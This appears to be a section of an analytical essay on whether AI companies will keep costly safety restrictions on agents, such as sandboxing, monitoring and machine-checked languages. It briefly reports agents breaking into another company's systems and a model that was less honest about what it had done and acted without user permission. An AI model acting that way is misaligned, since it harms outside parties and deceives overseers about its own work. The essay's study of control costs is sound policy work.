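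Anthropic did keep the safeguards it had introduced in May 2025, which include filters to stop its models helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It reports that it could do this alone at a reasonable cost. It gave up promises that it thought it might be unable to keep by itself, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research institute RAND considers currently impossible. Anthropic also gives other reasons, including uncertainty about when a model has crossed a danger threshold and a political climate hostile to regulation. This is the company's own account, but it fits the inequality's prediction that companies will keep affordable safeguards and drop very expensive ones.

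A leading AI company will sometimes accept large expenses and delays for security, as OpenAI did in 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new rules that require model-written code to run under stronger isolation and with tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI reports that the changes caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

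That 20% is a cost multiple of 1.2, near the lower end of the range for agents writing Rust instead of Python. So a company in the middle of the race will accept an overhead of this size for safety. But L and P were both unusually high at the time. OpenAI had just had a serious incident, and it announced the slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down, as TechSpot reports. It also chose sandboxes and monitors, which work with any language.

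In September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks unaided, but in tests it was less honest about what it had done and acted without asking users for permission. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release on safety grounds.

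The decision counts against the idea that competition always wins, but it is only weak evidence that OpenAI would keep a language restriction. Cancelling a release is a one-time loss, while a restriction causes losses every day. OpenAI also received much of the benefit itself, because an agent that deceives its users would have damaged its business. Earlier the same month, the company had released GPT-6 Astra even though the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than before (Gonzales, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). It accepted a loss of oversight in a model that it considered more capable and better aligned.

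Companies have also asked for rules that would bind everyone. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined a call for slower development that month. This is consistent with the position Askell and colleagues describe, in which each company would accept a restriction if its rivals also had to follow it. But calling for a rule is easy, and neither company has asked for one about programming languages.

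### If checking becomes the bottleneck

Contrary to the argument from competition, several people who work on programming languages and software expect machine-checked code to spread because it will save money.

Kleppmann explains that proofs used to be rare because, for most software, they cost more than the bugs they would prevent. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of C. Kleppmann gives three reasons to expect a change: AI will make proofs far cheaper, people will want proofs so that they can stop reviewing AI-written code, and a strict checker compensates for a model's tendency to make things up. The remaining obstacles are writing specifications and changing engineers' habits. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) agrees that AI-written code would gain a lot from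 stronger verification, and that models make verification tools easier to use.

De Moura (2026), who created Lean, goes further in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, arguing that once AI can write verified software as easily as unverified software, verification is "no longer a cost". Testing and approval already take more time than programming in fields such as aerospace and medical devices, and account for most of the total. If a company now spends months testing code for a new chip, an AI that wrote and proved the code together could reduce this to hours. To make specifications easier to produce, de Moura suggests that people and AI write a slow program that is obviously correct. AI can then write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same answer.

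A contributor to the Scala forum discussion *The role of the Scala language and compiler and tooling* likewise predicts that code will become very easy to produce, but that establishing trust in it will remain difficult. AdaCore, which sells tools for Ada and SPARK, argues that in certified industries, reviewing AI-written code largely cancels out the time saved in writing it. De Moura and AdaCore both have an interest in this forecast, but their reasoning does not depend on that interest.

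These people expect C in the inequality to become negative. To use invented figures, suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs two hours to review a small program that cost $1 to write. If the program came with a proof, the engineer would only need to read the specification, which might take half an hour. The company would then save money as long as the verified program cost less than $151 to write. In the Djinnlang experiment, Claude's first verified programs cost an average of $120 and GPT-6 Astra's about $5, so both would be cheap enough. However, GPT-6 Astra's code was so short that reading the specification instead would have saved little time.

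A more serious problem for the forecast is that many companies may skip the review. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy admitting to accepting every change an AI makes without reading it. A company that already works this way has no review for a proof to replace, so it will see only the extra cost. The forecast is therefore strongest where rules or customers require evidence that software is correct.

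It also applies mainly to software that people keep. No engineer would review ten lines of code that an agent writes to send an email and then discards, so a checked language would have to save time by replacing the confirmations that users click through. That could help agents that work unsupervised, but nobody has measured it.

Use of Lean is growing, though from a small base. Amazon has used it to verify Cedar, the part of its cloud software that controls who may do what, and Microsoft is using it on a cryptographic library. A June 2026 presentation reports over 250,000 installations and more than 9,000 software repositories that depend on Lean (Lean, 2026). Many of these users are mathematicians, and installing Lean does not mean anyone is required to use it. Both industrial examples are security software, where mistakes are unusually expensive.

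### Four possible outcomes

Even if a restriction costs more than it returns, a company has other options than removing it. It can make exceptions, or keep the restriction only for some uses. The evidence for each outcome would look different:

| Outcome | What companies do | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | Remove the restriction | Agents that ran only checked programs begin to run Python and shell commands. Contracts and product descriptions stop mentioning the rule. |
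| Hollowing out | Keep the rule but multiply the exceptions | More code sits in `unsafe` blocks or carries `@assumeSafe` or `assume`. Permissions get wider, and contracts specify less about the result. |
| Retreat to high-risk uses | Keep the restriction where mistakes cost them most | Agents for payments, medical records or cryptography stay restricted, while general assistants do not. Certifiers and insurers write rules for those uses. |
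| General adoption | Make the restriction their normal way of working | Leading agents use checked languages by default, even where no customer or regulator asks for them. The extra cost shrinks or disappears. |

Hollowing out is the easiest of these to miss, and competition may favour it over open abandonment. An exception reduces C immediately, but R and P fall only if a customer or regulator finds out. A company can therefore keep selling the assurance while removing its substance, as can happen under MISRA C. Buyers could protect themselves by asking how many exceptions there are and how that number has changed, and by having someone read the specifications. A rise would not always be a bad sign, since an agent that starts to work with hardware or older code will need more exceptions.

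Proofs and strict limits on effects seem most likely to end up used only in high-risk work, as happened with SPARK. The payment example fits this pattern because the bank bears most of the losses and faces a regulator. The restrictions would still be worth a lot if they covered the agents that can do the most damage. The worrying gap would be agents that do AI research inside the leading companies, because they could cause great harm, mostly to outsiders, and the pressure to move fast is greatest there.

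General adoption is more plausible for ordinary type checking than for proofs. Type checking adds perhaps half to the cost of small programs and catches errors that someone would otherwise have to find later. Proofs would be generally adopted only if specifications became much cheaper to write and review, and perhaps only after a few expensive accidents with unverified code. The first sign would be companies without safety-critical products choosing proofs because proofs help them get software to customers sooner.

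A company is most likely to abandon a restriction outright if it adopted the restriction alone, the product's failures mainly hurt other people, and the restriction has a cost that customers can see. The maker of the coding assistant is in that position, and neither cheaper models nor a shared standard would by itself change its decision. If the cost of extra model use fell from $4 million to zero, the restriction would still cost the company $3 million for a return of $1.5 million. If all its rivals adopted the same rule and it recovered the $2.5 million in lost sales, the restriction would still cost $4.5 million. The company would keep the restriction if it recovered those sales and the cost of extra model use also fell to $1 million or less.
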